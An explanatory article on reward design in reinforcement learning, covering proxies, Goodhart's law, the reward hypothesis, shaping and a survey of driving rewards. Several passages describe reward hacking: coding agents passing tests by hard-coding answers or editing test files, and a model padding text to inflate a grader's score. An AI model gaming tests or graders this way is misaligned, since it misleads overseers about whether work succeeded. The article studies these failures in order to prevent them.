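# Real objectives and measurable proxies in choosing reinforcement learning for a task

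## What reinforcement learning optimises, and what a proxy is

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a higher score. The system tries something, a piece of code (or sometimes a person) returns a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the system so that behaviour with a high reward becomes more common. Nobody supplies the right action, whereas in supervised learning a program learns from examples that come with the right answers. Engineers use reinforcement learning to train game-playing programs, robot controllers, systems that choose advertisements, and large language models.

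People choose the reward before training begins. Sometimes it directly measures the result they want. Often it measures a proxy, which is something they can measure that usually goes along with that result. The training algorithm optimises the reward in the same way in both cases.

### The training loop

A robot stands at a fork in a maze. The left path leads to the exit and the right path to a dead end. The robot's policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, initially gives each path a probability of 0.5. The designers set a reward of 1 for reaching the exit and 0 for anything else.

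REINFORCE, one of the simplest training algorithms, records what the robot did and earned on each run through the maze, then changes the policy to make rewarded runs more likely (Murphy, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning*). Suppose the policy has one adjustable number, θ, and the probability of turning left is 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which is 0.5 when θ = 0. The robot goes left and earns 1. The algorithm adds to θ the product of a step size (say 1), the reward (1), and the rate at which the logarithm of the chosen action's probability grows with θ (here 0.5). This raises θ to 0.5 and the probability of turning left to 0.62. On the next run the robot goes right and earns 0, so θ stays the same. On the third run it goes left and earns 1 again, and the probability rises to 0.71. Eventually the robot turns left almost every time.

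The algorithm receives only a list of actions and a list of numbers, and none of its steps involves an exit. Larger systems take the same kinds of input, but they replace θ with a neural network of millions or billions of parameters. They also usually subtract a baseline from the reward, so that actions with better-than-usual results become more likely and the rest less so.

### Return, and the ranking of policies

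Most tasks take more than one step. A trajectory, written τ, is one complete record of situations and actions, such as one drive, one game or one conversation. If step t earns the reward r_t, the return of the trajectory is

G(τ) = r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + … = Σ γ^t r_t

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 1 the return is the plain sum of the rewards. Below 1, later rewards count for less. In Murphy's example γ is 0.99 and the only reward is 1 point at the goal: an agent that gets there in 15 steps has a return of 0.99^15, or about 0.86, and one that takes 17 steps gets 0.84. Discounting thus favours speed, and it keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end.

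*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) treats discounting, for tasks with a definite end, as an aid to learning and not part of what people want from the task. The choice of discount factor γ can still change which behaviour scores highest, because γ in effect sets a horizon beyond which rewards hardly count. Suppose one behaviour earns 1 point after one step and another earns 10 points after thirty. The second scores higher at γ = 0.99, where its 10 points are worth about 7.4, but lower at γ = 0.9, where they are worth about 0.42.

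The same policy can produce different trajectories, because both the policy and the world may involve chance. The score of a policy π is therefore its expected return, J(π) = E[G(τ)], which is the mean return over all the trajectories it might produce. Engineers can't observe J directly, so they estimate it by running the policy many times and averaging the returns.

J ranks all possible policies, and only that ranking can steer training. If the reward ignores walls, a robot that scrapes the wall on its way to the exit has the same J as one that does not. Training may produce the careful robot, but only by luck. A stronger algorithm does not help, because it can only get closer to the top of the ranking its designers gave it.

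In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) argue that a reward of "7" has meaning only through the preferences among policies that it induces. Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change how policies rank, but adding a point to every step may. In the maze, a robot that wandered for an hour would then outrank one that walked straight out.

### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton, co-author of the field's standard textbook, proposed the reward hypothesis in 2004. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a scalar (single-number) reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) turned this informal proposal into a theorem by working out what conditions a person's preferences must meet for it to hold.

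The theorem concerns preferences over histories (sequences of observations and actions) and lotteries over histories. Four of its conditions come from the classical theory of expected utility. Completeness requires that any two lotteries can be compared, even if the result is indifference. Transitivity rules out preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Under independence, anyone who prefers an apple to a banana must also prefer a coin that pays an apple or chocolate to an equally weighted coin that pays a banana or chocolate. Under continuity, if someone prefers an apple to a banana and a banana to chocolate, some gamble between apple and chocolate must be exactly as good as a sure banana. These four conditions guarantee a utility u for whole histories. The fifth, temporal γ-indifference, allows that utility to be split into rewards for single steps. If the same step t is put in front of two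 histories, the difference in value between them must change by a factor γ(t) that depends only on the step. The utility of a history h with t in front of it is then u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h), which is the formula for return with a discount that may vary from step to step. Preferences have such a reward if and only if they meet all five conditions.

Some ordinary goals violate these conditions. Suppose a taxi company wants the fastest service it can get while keeping the expected number of traffic violations under a limit. It prefers a slow plan that respects the limit to a fast plan that exceeds it. If each plan is mixed, half and half, with a third, extremely cautious plan, both mixtures respect the limit. The company now prefers the mixture containing the fast plan because it is quicker, and this reversal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues show that constrained goals can also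 violate continuity, and that a penalty on variable results can violate the fifth condition, though in their example the problem is fixed by including what has happened so far in the description of the situation. Abel and Ho recount a similar, older result that for any finite environment, there is some division of policies into good and bad that no reward based only on the latest step can express.

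Few people dispute the theorem. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts that the theorem settles the hypothesis as stated, and argues only that open-ended evolution is goal-directed in some other sense.

The theorem establishes that a suitable reward exists, but it doesn't identify that reward for an engineer with a task to automate. Bowling and colleagues provide a procedure for constructing it from the designer's own judgements. The procedure sorts every possible step, and every step repeated twice, by preference, and then searches for the break-even gamble that fixes the value of each. With ten possible steps, the designer could answer the necessary questions in an afternoon, but a car's camera can produce more distinct images than anyone could rank.

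When the designer holds the preferences and a separate system does the learning, Bowling and colleagues define the reward on what the designer observes. Their theorem therefore assumes that everything the designer cares about shows up somewhere in those observations, but some things, such as a passenger's discomfort, may not.

A correct reward function for driving may exist and still be hard to specify. Knox and colleagues list progress towards the destination, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passenger's experience and effects on everyone outside the car. A designer would have to quantify each of these and weigh them against one another. In practice, they write, the correct reward function is "rarely clear". Shi and Knox (2026) add in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* that people typically cannot measure their fundamental objectives directly,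 so they substitute quantities they can measure. They suggest a satisfaction score for passenger discomfort, and peak acceleration or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) for collisions. The collision measure is reasonable, but an emergency stop that prevents a collision would score badly on it.

The true objective is the result that the people responsible for a task want, whether or not anyone can measure it. A proxy reward is a measurable reward that they use in its place during training.

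### How a reward can relate to the objective

In chess, the reward can be the objective itself. If the aim is to win games, a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss captures that aim fully, and a program can apply the rules without error to determine who has won. But a company that builds a chess tutor wants its pupils to improve, so for that company the same reward is only a proxy.

A reward can also measure the objective with some error. Suppose the aim is to cut a building's energy use, and the heating controller's reward is the negative of a noisy meter's reading. If the errors average out to zero whatever the controller does, they don't change J, which depends only on the mean reward, but they make policies slower to compare. If daily readings scatter around the truth with a standard deviation of 3 kilowatt-hours and two policies differ by 1 kilowatt-hour a day, then, ignoring the weather,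 it takes about 70 days of each policy before the measured difference is likely to reach twice its standard error. A meter that always reads 5 per cent low is also harmless if the reward depends only on energy, but if the designers also subtract points for cold rooms, they give energy slightly too little weight. The dangerous errors are those that vary with the policy. If the controller turns the heating down and the occupants plug in electric heaters on a circuit that the meter does not cover, the reading falls while consumption rises.

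Murphy gives online advertising as a standard application, in which the system picks an advertisement for each page and the expected reward is the rate at which people click. For a business that earns money per click, that is close to the objective. For a news site that wants satisfied readers, clicks are only correlated with the objective, since people tend to click on things they turn out to like but also click on headlines that oversell the article. Unlike a perfect energy meter, which would show the energy used, a perfect click counter would still not measure satisfaction, and more data of the same kind would not help.

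The meter reading and the click count are both proxy rewards by the definition above, but the click count is far riskier. Clicks track satisfaction for the headlines the site already publishes, but training searches for new headlines, for which that link may not hold. This risk is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to fail once it becomes a target.

### Two separate questions

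Anyone who proposes a reward has to ask whether it is the right quantity and whether anyone can observe it within the training horizon, the time within which an outcome must arrive to influence training.

The training horizon has little to do with the length of a trajectory. Murphy mentions clinical trials in which the system makes one decision per patient, which treatment to give. The trajectory is one step long, but the outcome that matters may take years. A chess game takes dozens of moves, but a computer playing against itself has the result almost at once.

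Practitioners distinguish between whether a task has a good proxy and whether that proxy is practical to use in training. Shi and Knox treat an objective with no measurable proxy and a proxy that nobody can observe during training as separate problems with different remedies. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* names five properties that make a task easy to train on. It lists fast checking (a few seconds per solution) separately from agreement about what a good solution is and from a tight correlation between the check and real quality. Willison (2025) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who says a practice environment has to be "rewardable" and also efficient enough to allow very many attempts.

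All four combinations of answers occur:

| | Observable within the training horizon | Arrives too late |
|---|---|---|
| Right quantity | A proof checker's verdict, within seconds, where the aim is a valid proof of a given statement | Survival five years after treatment, where the aim is that patients live longer |
| Wrong quantity | Clicks, where the aim is satisfied readers | Exam grades at sixteen, where a reading tutor for six-year-olds aims at adults who read for pleasure |

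The proof checker has neither of the problems that the other examples show. Survival is exactly what the designers want to measure, but it takes too long to observe. Clicks are recorded within a second but don't measure what the designers want to know. The reading tutor has both problems, and faster grades would fix only the delay.

A reward that arrives sooner is often a worse measure of the real objective. A hospital that cannot wait five years to see whether patients survive might train on whether a tumour shrinks within eight weeks. That reward arrives in time, but a drug can shrink tumours without lengthening lives, so the hospital has to reconsider whether it is optimising the right quantity.

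## Asking whether a reward is the objective or a stand-in

In August 2026 Shi and Knox published a procedure for working out what a task is for before writing a reward for it. They took the idea from decision analysis, the study of how people can make better choices, where the usual advice is to decide what you value before you compare options.

### From a list of aims to measurable outcomes

The designer lists every aim of the task and asks why each one matters. Often it matters because it serves a deeper aim, so the designer asks why that one matters too, and continues until only fundamental objectives remain, which people want for their own sake. In Shi and Knox's driving example, "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" matter because they save time, and "avoid tolls" and "take fuel efficient routes" because they save money. "Drive safely" and "drive smoothly" matter because they reduce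 collisions and passenger discomfort. A reward for avoiding traffic would send the car on a long detour even when the busy road was faster, whereas a reward for saving time lets the training algorithm choose the road.

The questions could go on forever, because the passenger wants to save time to get to work, and works to earn money. Shi and Knox tell designers to stop once the fundamental objectives satisfactorily cover the original list. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, define a fundamental objective as an end in itself for the situation at hand. Knowledge can therefore be a fundamental objective for someone who studies because they like knowing things, but not for someone who studies only to get a pay rise. For a car, saving time is a reasonable place to stop, because the car can affect the passenger's salary only by arriving early or late.

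It is hard to make a complete list of objectives. Bond and colleagues asked business students to write down the objectives that mattered in choosing a business school, a choice they had all recently made, and then showed them a master list of 28 possible objectives. The 62 students who completed the exercise correctly had written down 7.4 objectives on average. They ticked an average of 13.6 on the master list, and 7.6 of those matched nothing they had written. Of these students, 71 per cent had missed at least one of their own top five. A designer working alone to list the aims of driving will probably miss some too, so it makes sense to borrow lists from similar tasks and to ask passengers and pedestrians.

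The designer then looks for measurable quantities, called outcome variables, for each fundamental objective. Time is measured as trip duration in seconds, and cost is measured in dollars. For collisions and discomfort, the designer uses the looser stand-ins already described, which are peak acceleration or jerk and a satisfaction score. A reward built from all four is therefore a proxy, even though two of its parts are close to exact.

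Shi and Knox offer remedies for three problems. If an objective has no measure, the designer splits it into more concrete parts that do, so discomfort might become motion sickness, noise and cabin temperature. If a measure exists but can't be observed during training, the designer replaces it with something that causes it. For example, a simulator has no passengers to survey, but it can compute jerk. If the system could game a measure, the designer adds more measures, so that scoring well on all of them requires behaviour close to what people want. This works only if the measures have different loopholes. If a taxi firm added repeat bookings and complaint counts to its satisfaction score, discounts might improve all three without making any ride smoother.

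### Replacing an outcome with its causes

Shi and Knox give a formal rule for when causes can take the place of an outcome. The designer draws a graph with an arrow from each variable to every variable it affects. A reward covers an outcome if it contains the outcome or covers all of the outcome's direct causes. Suppose jerk, cabin temperature and trip duration are the only causes of passenger satisfaction. A reward that contains all three covers satisfaction, but one that leaves out trip duration does not, because a slow trip would annoy passengers without lowering the reward.

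Shi and Knox prove that a set of variables covers the chosen outcomes if and only if it blocks every causal path from the graph's starting points to those outcomes. If a passenger survey costs 5 units and each of the three causes costs 1 unit to measure, covering the outcomes with the causes is cheaper, at 3 units. A standard network-flow algorithm finds the cheapest cover efficiently, even in a large graph.

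The proof concerns the graph that the designer drew. Shi and Knox assume that causal relationships are "determinable", by experts or perhaps automatically, but some causes may never have had an observable effect. Suppose passengers hate passing close to cyclists. If the firm's human drivers always kept their distance, its records don't link close passing to satisfaction, and the graph has no arrow for it. The three causes still count as a full cover, and training can produce a car that saves time by squeezing past cyclists. A survey would have detected the passengers' alarm even though nobody had predicted it, and replacing an outcome with its causes gives up that protection.

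The method can also remove arrows that the designer knows about. Trip time and collisions affect each other, but the algorithm needs a graph without loops, so Shi and Knox keep only the arrow from trip time to collisions. If no other arrow led to collisions, their rule would accept trip time alone as a cover for both, and the designer would reward short trips as a stand-in for safety. A real graph would contain other causes of collisions, but the rule doesn't require the designer to look for them.

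Even with a complete graph, the reward has to combine the causes correctly. Shi and Knox combine them with a weighted sum. Passengers dislike both a cold car and a hot one, so no single weight on temperature can be right. The designer would have to reward closeness to a comfortable temperature instead.

Rewarding a cause in its own right can also be dangerous. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives a small example. An agent starts in a state worth 0 points per step. Each attempt to leave has a small probability ε of taking it to a preparatory state, where it loses 1 point per step. From there it can stay put or move on to a goal worth M points, after which it returns to the start. With ε = 0.01 and M = 100, an agent that always moves on takes about 102 steps per cycle and earns 99 points, or 0.97 per step. Suppose the designer knows that preparation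 leads to the goal and so rewards each step of it with 5 points instead of −1. Moving on now earns 105 points per cycle, or about 1.03 per step, but staying in the preparatory state earns 5 per step. The best policy under the new reward is to stay there forever, which averages −1 per step under the original reward, the worst possible result.

Marklund and colleagues attribute the failure to the agent being unable to return to the goal often but able to stay easily in the preparatory state. Shi and Knox warn against shaping, which means adding rewards for intermediate behaviour to speed up learning, but their method allows it when the other terms give the system too little to learn from.

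### Two plain tests

A designer can look for these faults without drawing a graph. One test is whether the return could rise while the result people want stayed the same. The other is whether the people responsible would be content with the highest possible return if they knew nothing else about what happened.

Knox, in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, gives an example of a reward that fails the rising-return test. An agent on a grid should reach a goal square as quickly as possible. Suppose it earns 1 point for every step towards the goal and 0 for any other step. An agent that shuffles back and forth then earns a point every two moves without ever arriving. If the agent instead loses 1 point for every step until it reaches the goal, the return is minus the time taken, which can rise only if the agent arrives sooner. Knox's advice is to "specify how to measure outcomes,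 not how to achieve them".

A reward that is only a stand-in for the objective isn't always harmful. If a passenger only needs to arrive by nine, a reward for speed keeps rising even when going faster no longer improves the result. This becomes a problem when the car sacrifices something else to arrive earlier, such as a safe distance from the car in front.

The contentment test is easier to apply when the return has a plain meaning, which Knox recommends for its own sake. Someone who wants a chess program to win would be satisfied to hear that it wins as often as possible. But a passenger who hears only that the trip took the shortest possible time will want to know whether the car hit anyone. Anything people would still ask about is an objective that the reward may have left out.

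The rising-return test works only if somebody thinks of the bad behaviour. The contentment test doesn't require that, but the people who answer can forget their own objectives, as the business students did. Both are quick first checks, but comparing the reward with people's rankings of actual trajectories is more thorough.

### What practitioners look for

Companies that offer reinforcement learning as a service have published criteria of their own. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a service that lets customers train one of the company's language models on their own task. The customer supplies a grader, a program or another model that scores each answer, and the score is the reward. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company closed the service to new customers in May 2026 and will accept no new training jobs after 6 January 2027, but the advice in *Reinforcement fine-tuning*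 applies equally well to other platforms.

The grader must work without a person, because training scores several answers to every question over many rounds. Experts who work separately, with the same information as the model, should reach the same answers. The model must already succeed occasionally. In REINFORCE, the policy changes in proportion to the reward, so a model that always scores 0 never changes. A model that always gets full marks can't improve its score.

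The task should also be hard to get right by guessing. On a question with four options, a model that guesses at random is right a quarter of the time, and training then reinforces whatever reasoning came before the guess. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* adds that scores should rise gradually as answers improve, and that designers should guard against shortcuts that earn high scores without skill.

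Microsoft (2026) gives similar advice for its own service. It prefers deterministic graders, such as exact matching or a short program, because they are faster, cheaper and more reproducible than language-model graders. It advises designers to avoid rewards that are too sparse or too uniform, to build a grader that reflects "real task quality as reliably as possible", and to validate it on varied, real inputs.

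Wei's broader claim, the "verifier's law", is that the easier it is to verify solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it. The five properties Wei lists are agreement on what counts as good, fast checking, the ability to check many solutions at once, a tight correlation between the check and quality, and a reward that ranks solutions by degree.

Each of these criteria tests at least one of three things. Measurability is whether anyone can score results consistently without spending too much time or money. Learnability is whether the scores vary in a way that lets the algorithm improve the policy. Fidelity is whether a higher score means more of what people want.

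| Criterion | Source | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Grading needs no person in the loop | OpenAI | Measurability |
| Experts agree on good answers | OpenAI, Wei | Measurability |
| Checks are fast and can run in parallel | Wei | Measurability |
| Grader is deterministic | Microsoft | Measurability |
| Model already succeeds sometimes | OpenAI | Learnability |
| Scores are graded or well spread | OpenAI, Microsoft, Wei | Learnability |
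| Lucky guesses earn little | OpenAI | Learnability, partly fidelity |
| Score correlates tightly with quality | Wei | Fidelity |
| Grader reflects real quality and resists shortcuts | OpenAI, Microsoft | Fidelity |

Most of the criteria concern measurability and learnability, which are easier to check. A designer can time a grader or count a model's successes in an afternoon. Checking whether the score tracks real quality requires another measure of quality, which the task often lacks. Even if the score correlates closely with quality at first, it may stop doing so on the new solutions that training produces, as with the news site's headlines.

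A task can meet every measurability criterion and still have the wrong reward. Karpathy lists "amount of time spent watching videos" among the verifiable tasks on which AI progresses quickly, alongside maths and code. Everyone can agree on how long someone watched, and a computer can record it immediately, but few people would consider watching time a goal in itself.

Making a reward easier to learn from can also make it less faithful to the objective. A smooth score gives partial credit, but partial success may be useless. A bridge design that meets nine of ten safety requirements might earn 0.9, though nobody should build it. Decision analysts put more weight on fidelity to the objective. *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives* lists five desirable properties of a measure, and two of them, being comprehensive and being direct, concern its relation to the objective.

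Practitioners often call a task "hard to verify", but tasks can be hard to verify for different reasons. *Benchmarking Real Work* distinguishes tasks whose goal is unclear from tasks whose goal is clear but whose success is hard to check. Checking can take a lot of work, as when someone has to trace every claim in a long essay. It can also be slow. Wei's example is a diet of bison and broccoli, which anyone can propose in a sentence but which would take years to evaluate.

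A task can also look impossible to verify because current attempts are so bad. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes giving one research-reproduction task to 12 models spanning three years of progress. The earliest models got so little right that they could not have earned marks on any check. More money can pay for an expensive check, and better models may eventually produce something worth grading, but neither helps if people haven't decided what they want.

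Wei points out that preparation can make a task much easier to verify. With an answer key, anyone can mark a maths competition, and with good test cases, a computer can check a program in seconds. But a system rewarded by these checks learns to match the key or pass the tests, so its usefulness depends on how well they represent what people want.

### Four automatic checks

Proving a given formal statement is the most favourable of four common tasks. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check, the checker accepts a proof only if every step follows. If the aim is to prove that exact statement, acceptance is the objective, barring a bug in the checker. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons on training language models, says that verifiable rewards are hard to game "when the proxy equals the goal", which is the case here.

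Most mathematicians, however, start from a theorem in ordinary language, which someone has to translate into a formal statement. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set (roughly, one that is closed and bounded) attains its maximum. This means there is a single point where the function is at least as large as it is anywhere else. A careless translator might write only that for every point there is some point where the function is at least as large. That is true of any function, because each point can be paired with itself, so the checker would accept a one-line proof. In a pilot study on graduate-level analysis, *The Faithfulness Gap* found that 19 per cent of an automatic translator's statements differed in meaning from the originals.

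A translation may also contain contradictory assumptions, from which any conclusion can be proved. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes automatic checks for such empty statements, but finds that spotting many defects still requires understanding the mathematics. People who want to know why a theorem is true also need more than confirmation that its proof is valid. A formal proof can pass the checker without following the human argument it came from, and *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) examines whether it does follow that argument.

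Medical coding looks almost as tidy. After each visit, a doctor must translate the diagnoses into codes from ICD-10, a standard list of more than 70,000 entries. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Cracking the Medical Code*, Brendan Fortuner of Ambience Healthcare describes using OpenAI's service to train a model for this task. The reward was an F1 score, which balances the share of the model's codes that are correct against the share of the correct codes that it finds. According to Ambience Healthcare, at least four expert clinicians agreed on the reference codes for each visit, and the trained model did 27 per cent better than 18 physicians.

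The reference codes are uncertain. Fortuner reports that two expert panels matched each other at an F1 of about 80 to 85 per cent, so a model that scored much higher would be learning one panel's habits. Agreement can be far lower, as in *Leveraging Electronic Health Records in International Humanitarian Clinics for Population Health Research*, where two coders agreed completely on 13.69 per cent of 1,570 visits with several diagnosis codes.

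F1 also treats a missing code and an extra one as equally bad, but the hospital does not. Ben Shahshahani of Cleveland Clinic, which uses Ambience's software, says in the same interview that overcoding carries penalties and serious legal consequences. Suppose a visit has five correct codes. A model that finds four and adds nothing scores 0.89. A model that finds all five and adds one unsupported code scores 0.91, so the answer that could get the hospital into trouble earns the higher reward. The designer could penalise extra codes more heavily, but the reward would still measure agreement with a panel, while the hospital wants accurate records and claims that survive an audit.

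In software repair, a system changes a faulty program until it passes its tests. People want a program that works, but the tests cover only some of the inputs it will receive. If ten tests check a sorting function, a program that stores the ten expected answers passes them all without sorting anything. A system that can edit the test files can pass even more easily, and coding agents have found ways to pass tests without solving the problem. Hidden tests and locked files make both tricks harder, but a program that passes can still be insecure, slow or impossible to maintain. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) includes verifiable rewards in maths and coding among its examples of proxies.

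There is no obvious way to check whether a summary is useful, because that depends on who is reading it and why. A doctor who needs to spot a drug interaction and a manager who needs to plan a budget want different summaries of the same report. Microsoft recommends language-model graders for tasks like this. Such a grader might score accuracy, completeness and length, but each score can rise without the reader being any better informed.

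Ambience ran into this problem when it trained a model to write up physical examinations. A language model graded the write-ups against a rubric. Fortuner says the model first inflated its score by reporting the same finding in different words, so the engineers penalised repetition. The model then drifted away from clinical language, writing things like "Grandpa's heart sounds good", because the rubric covered clinical quality but not style. The engineers gave style a quarter of the weight. Clinicians preferred the final version, and their preference, which was not part of the rubric, showed that it was better. The engineers were in effect adding measures one at a time, as Shi and Knox suggest, but they discovered each missing objective only after the write-ups had fallen short on it.

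### Does a narrow task make its check the objective?

An engineer might object that this standard is too strict for a reward. If the task is "make these tests pass", then passing them is the objective by definition, and the program's quality is someone else's concern.

Sometimes the reward is the objective. Wei mentions the problem of finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven unit hexagons. Anyone who wants the answer wants exactly what the check measures, however strange the solution looks. The reward can also be the whole objective for a system that does only part of the work. If a mathematician writes the formal statement and takes responsibility for whether it captures the intended meaning, the proof-writing system only needs to prove it.

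In software tasks, the reward is usually a stand-in for the objective, since people object to some of the ways to earn it. Suppose the system makes the tests pass by deleting the ones that fail. If the engineer objects, passing the tests was never the whole objective. The engineer can add a rule against deleting tests, then another against hard-coding the expected answers, but each rule comes from the wider aim of having a program that works. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) suggests treating a designed reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations they had in mind. Someone who writes "make these tests pass" is probably thinking of fixing the code.

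## Checking a reward function against human judgement

Most people can say which of two drives across town was better, though few could say how many points either deserves. These comparisons are enough to test a reward function before training anything on it. The designer calculates the return of each drive and checks whether the one people prefer has the higher return.

Knox and colleagues based a set of eight checks partly on this idea and applied them to 19 papers on learned driving. For ten of the papers they reconstructed the reward in detail, mostly by writing to the researchers. The papers appeared between 2017 and 2020, so the counts show how capable researchers wrote rewards then and aren't evidence about cars now on the road.

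| Check | What the designer looks for | What the survey found |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Points for presumed good technique, on top of points for outcomes | Clearly present in 13 of 19 papers |
| Preference order | Pairs of drives that people and the reward rank differently | 7 of 9 rewards ranked a crash above staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | The chance of a crash at which driving stops scoring higher than parking | All 9 allowed worse driving than a drunk teenager's |
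| Learnable loopholes | Bad behaviour in a trained system that raises its return | A racing car that always kept to the middle of the track |
| Missing attributes | Outcomes people care about that the reward omits | No count; passenger comfort is the example |
| Redundant attributes | One outcome counted twice | No count; collision penalties and repair bills overlap |
| Trial-and-error design | A reward tuned until one system behaved well | All 8 teams that described their process |
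| Incomplete description | Gaps in the published reward, discount factor, ending conditions or step length | 9 of 10 papers |

A reward function that fails any of the first four checks has a fault, but failing one of the last four is only a warning. For example, penalising both collisions and repair bills counts the same dent twice, but a designer may have good reason to keep both penalties, because the first also covers injuries and the second also covers wear.

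### The right order and the wrong odds

Suppose a reward function gives a return of 10 for a successful drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. Most people would rank these outcomes in the same order. Seven of the nine reward functions that Knox and colleagues could test this way failed to match the human ranking. One, published with the driving simulator CARLA, gave a point for every metre of progress and, on their reading, deducted only 0.00002 points for wrecking the car completely. By their estimate, a car that crashed halfway along a one-kilometre route earned 501 points, while a car that stayed parked earned none.

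The reward with returns of 10, 0 and −50 passes the order test, but it fails when the outcome is uncertain. If the car completes the drive with probability p and otherwise crashes, setting out has an expected return of 10p − 50(1 − p), while staying parked has a return of 0. The two are equal at p = 5/6, so the reward favours driving whenever the chance of a crash is below one in six, even at risks that hardly anyone would accept.

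Knox and colleagues call this break-even probability an indifference point and convert it into kilometres per collision to compare it with human drivers. At p = 5/6, the car completes five drives for every crash. If the crash happens halfway through a drive, the car covers 5.5 drive lengths per collision, or 55 km if each drive is 10 km long.

Only two of the nine published rewards ranked parking above crashing, and their indifference points were even lower. One was used to train a car to cross junctions. It deducted 10 points for a collision and gave 1 for getting across, but it also deducted points for time, so a car that sat still until the time limit lost a point. Its indifference point was a collision every 0.11 km. The other was used to train a car to drive through crowds, and its indifference point was a collision every 1.02 km. Knox and colleagues roughly estimate that even this is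 2,000 times the collision rate of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American driver, who would therefore have a collision about every 2,000 km. Both tasks covered difficult stretches of 20 to 40 metres, where more collisions per kilometre are expected than on an average road, but that is unlikely to account for a factor of 2,000.

With 10 km drives, a crash would have to score about −2,000 for the reward function to require driving even as safe as a drunk teenager's. This estimate assumes that drinking multiplies the crash risk by 37, so requiring driving as safe as a sober teenager's would take a crash score of about −75,000.

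Training can still reduce crashes past the indifference point, because between two policies that both drive, the one with fewer crashes scores higher if it is no slower. But when avoiding a crash means driving more slowly or waiting longer at a junction, the size of the penalty determines how much delay can be added before the safer policy scores lower, and with a penalty of 50 that is very little.

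A better argument for small penalties is that a car that drives badly at the start of training would learn from a penalty of 75,000 never to move, and so would never improve. Knox and colleagues accept this but answer that the true reward is part of the task description and shouldn't depend on how well the car currently drives. They suggest starting from a policy that can already drive, or starting with a low penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves.

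To set the true value of each outcome, Knox and colleagues suggest expressing it in money. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, so if a completed trip is worth $20 to the passenger, one death cancels out the value of 580,000 trips. People will object to the figure, but they can see what they are objecting to, which they can't with a reward of −50 that has no unit.

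The discount factor also affects these results. Knox and colleagues calculated every return without discounting, though nearly all the papers trained with it. In a later lecture, Knox lists discounting as a separate cause of misalignment. At γ = 0.99 and ten steps a second, a 50-point penalty for a crash thirty seconds away shrinks to about 2.5 points. A reward function that passes the risk check without discounting can therefore fail it at the discount factor used in training.

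### Points for good technique

In 13 of the 19 papers, the reward function gave points for driving in a way the designers thought was good, as well as for the results. These functions rewarded keeping to the centre of the lane, overtaking, steering straight or leaving a wide gap, or took points off for changing lanes. Each of these rules is sensible most of the time, but a penalty for changing lanes also applies when the car moves over to avoid a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

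Shi and Knox warn against reward shaping, which means giving the system extra points along the way to a goal. If the only points come at the end of a half-hour drive, an untrained system almost never earns any, so the extra points give it something to learn from. But they can also change which policy is best, and the designer may not notice because the system does learn faster.

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer chooses a function Φ, called a potential, that gives every situation s a number, such as minus the distance to the goal. When the system moves from s to s′, its reward becomes

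r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole trajectory, nearly all the extra terms cancel. The first step adds γΦ(s_1) − Φ(s_0). The second, discounted by γ, adds γ²Φ(s_2) − γΦ(s_1), which cancels the γΦ(s_1) from the first. Later terms cancel in the same way, leaving only −Φ(s_0), provided that the trajectory never ends or that Φ is zero where it does. The extra terms therefore shift the return of every trajectory from the same starting state by the same amount, so the ranking of those trajectories and the best policy stay the same.

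Potential-based shaping fixes the earlier grid example, where an agent could collect points forever by shuffling back and forth. If Φ is minus the distance to the goal and γ is 1, a step towards the goal earns 1 point and a step away loses 1, so shuffling earns nothing net. An agent that starts five squares from the goal gains exactly five extra points by any route that reaches it.

An ad hoc bonus does not cancel out in this way. Points for keeping to the centre of the lane add up for as long as the car stays there, and nothing later takes them back. The designers of the racing car in the survey wrote that their car took poor lines partly because it "will always try to remain in the track center". Of the eight closely studied papers that used shaping, theirs was the only one to discuss its undesirable effects, and none separated the shaping from the true reward.

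A reward with several parts doesn't always have this problem, even though a car can always gain on one part by losing on another. Knox and colleagues distinguish trades between things people care about from trades that give up one of those things for something nobody wanted, such as when a car accepts a higher risk of collision to stay in the middle of its lane. Burning more fuel to avoid a collision is a good trade if people care about both and the reward weights them correctly.

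### Putting a number on agreement

When Knox and colleagues wrote their survey, they had found no research on how to measure the degree to which a reward matches people's interests. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed such a measure, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks a set of trajectories, or of gambles between trajectories. The designer computes the expected return of each one and then goes through every pair that the person compared. P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward put in the same order, and Q the number they put in opposite orders. X₀ counts pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ pairs tied only in the person's ranking. The coefficient is

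σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

This is Kendall's tau-b, a standard statistic for comparing two rankings. It is 1 when the rankings agree on every pair and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

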